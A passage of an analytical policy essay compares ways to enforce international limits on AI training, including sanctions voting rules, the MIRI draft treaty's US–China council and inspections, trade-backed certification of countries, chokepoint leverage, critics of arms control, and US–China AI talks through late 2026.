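Majority voting can enforce the agreement with a milder punishment than either letting any one state act or requiring unanimity. If any one state can trigger punishment, as in snapback, nearly every violator is punished, but so are half of the compliant states. Requiring unanimity protects compliant states but leaves half the violators unpunished. Real votes aren't independent, though, and three allies that always vote together are no more reliable than one state.

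A majority of the panel would also need Washington to carry out its decisions. The United States could promise to impose and lift dollar sanctions whenever the panel ruled that it should. It might still spare a useful partner, as it did with Halkbank, or keep sanctions in place for another reason. The panel would make such a breach obvious, but it couldn't force JPMorgan to reopen an account.

### An agreement run by Washington and Beijing

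The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organization that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty would create a council, initially made up of just the United States and China. The council would need consensus to act, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

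The draft would ban training that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Training that uses between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in declared facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the upper limit, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

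This gives China power over American developers, because they couldn't lawfully start a medium-sized training run without Chinese inspectors' consent. China has less power once training begins. The technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities, but the United States could veto the order.

Inspections of suspicious sites raise a similar problem. The council approves them, so a suspected member could block an inspection of itself unless the detailed inspection rules override the need for consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, avoids this because its council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote, in which neither the accuser nor the accused takes part.

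Scher and colleagues propose responding to violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and allowing countries to escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. Countries outside the agreement would be denied AI chips and the equipment to make them. These measures could put great pressure on a middle-sized country. Between the two council members, the United States and China, the United States would still hold the main economic weapon, and China's strongest response to a serious American violation might be to resume racing. That would hurt both countries, so Washington might doubt that Beijing would do it over a small violation.

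### Certification backed by trade

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose using access to markets to enforce AI standards. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, based on whether each country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

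Aviation already works somewhat like this. The UN's aviation agency sets standards, but individual countries decide whose planes may land. FATF's lists work similarly, though banks do much of the punishing. Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties more likely to achieve their goals when trade or finance laws back them up.

In the strongest version, a country would have to write the trade bans into its own law to get certified. Enforcement would then be the default, and countries that wanted to spare a violator would have to organize a rule change. That reverses the usual problem, in which each country hopes another will bear the cost of punishing violators.

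This design could punish the United States without using dollars. Suppose American developers would lose sales worth 30 in the EU, 10 in Britain and 10 in Japan if their country lost its certificate, while the country would gain 35 by violating the agreement. The total loss of 50 would be enough to deter a violation. If the EU left the agreement, the loss would fall to 20, less than the gain from violating. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this danger and warn that one key state's exit could trigger a cascade of others.

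| | Scher and colleagues | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges compliance | The United States and China, helped by a technical body | An international organization that certifies countries |
| Who inspects American developers | American and Chinese inspectors | American regulators |
| Main penalties | Sanctions and loss of chips, with escalation if needed | Loss of trade in AI products and inputs |
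| What could punish the United States | China refusing to approve training, or resuming its own | Other countries refusing to buy American AI |
| Secret military projects | Covered | Not covered |

Using national regulators protects companies' secrets, but it leaves the United States largely inspecting itself. The organization could withdraw its certificate if American oversight was obviously weak. It would have more trouble catching a violation that American regulators wanted to hide, and a government could avoid the rules altogether by moving a project into its military. Trager and colleagues would also give the countries with the most advanced AI more influence on the organization's board. This might be necessary to get them to join, but it would make it harder to withdraw their certificates.

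### A hub on each side

Parties that control different hubs could also deter each other. The Netherlands has jurisdiction over the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan over most advanced chip factories, and China over most rare-earth refining. An agreement could commit each of them to cut off any violator, including the United States.

China and the United States traded suspensions in 2025, which suggests that control of rare earths can make Washington bargain. But Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before others find new suppliers.

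The Dutch and Taiwanese hubs might last longer but would be harder to use against Washington. The Netherlands relies on American security guarantees, and its banks need dollars. Taiwan depends even more on American protection. SWIFT's suspension of Iranian banks in 2018 despite European objections suggests that legal control over a hub isn't enough when its operator and the banks that own it fear American sanctions.

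Mutual threats have another drawback. If states use the same rare earths and dollar accounts as weapons in trade disputes, a state may be cut off for reasons unrelated to AI, which increases $R$. An agreement would need to reserve some penalties for violations of its own limits.

Critics of arms control would rather use American hubs to hold China back regardless of what it promises. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would cheat on an agreement while American courts would make American companies obey it. They think inspection is close to hopeless because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They cite estimates that the West will control chips and chipmaking tools for another five to ten years, and want to deny China access to both as broadly as possible.

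Their objection to inspection is strong against rules about how people use a model, but weaker against limits on training, which needs thousands of specialized chips in one place or closely connected. If governments can track chips well enough to deny them to China, they should be able to count many of them for an agreement. Their policy also sets $R$ close to $G$, since China would lose access whether or not it limited its AI. The policy might slow China down, but it would give Beijing no reason to comply with an agreement.

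### US–China talks up to December 2026

Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any limits on AI that would need enforcing. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They match closely, except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. Both governments expected the next exchange in or by November.

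Treasury Secretary Bessent, who also runs the sanctions campaign against Iran, described the dialogue's aims before the presidents met again in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and let each side alert the other to serious incidents. These aims resemble the confidence-building that Scher and colleagues would start with on a staged path to their treaty. They don't include inspections, penalties or a cap on training.

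The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 produced little more. According to the Chinese account, cooperation on AI would increase, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

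The American rule on rented AI chips also took effect that day, over the objections of China's foreign and commerce ministries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the presidents had not resolved their dispute over chips and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before the trade truce was due to expire on January 10, 2027.
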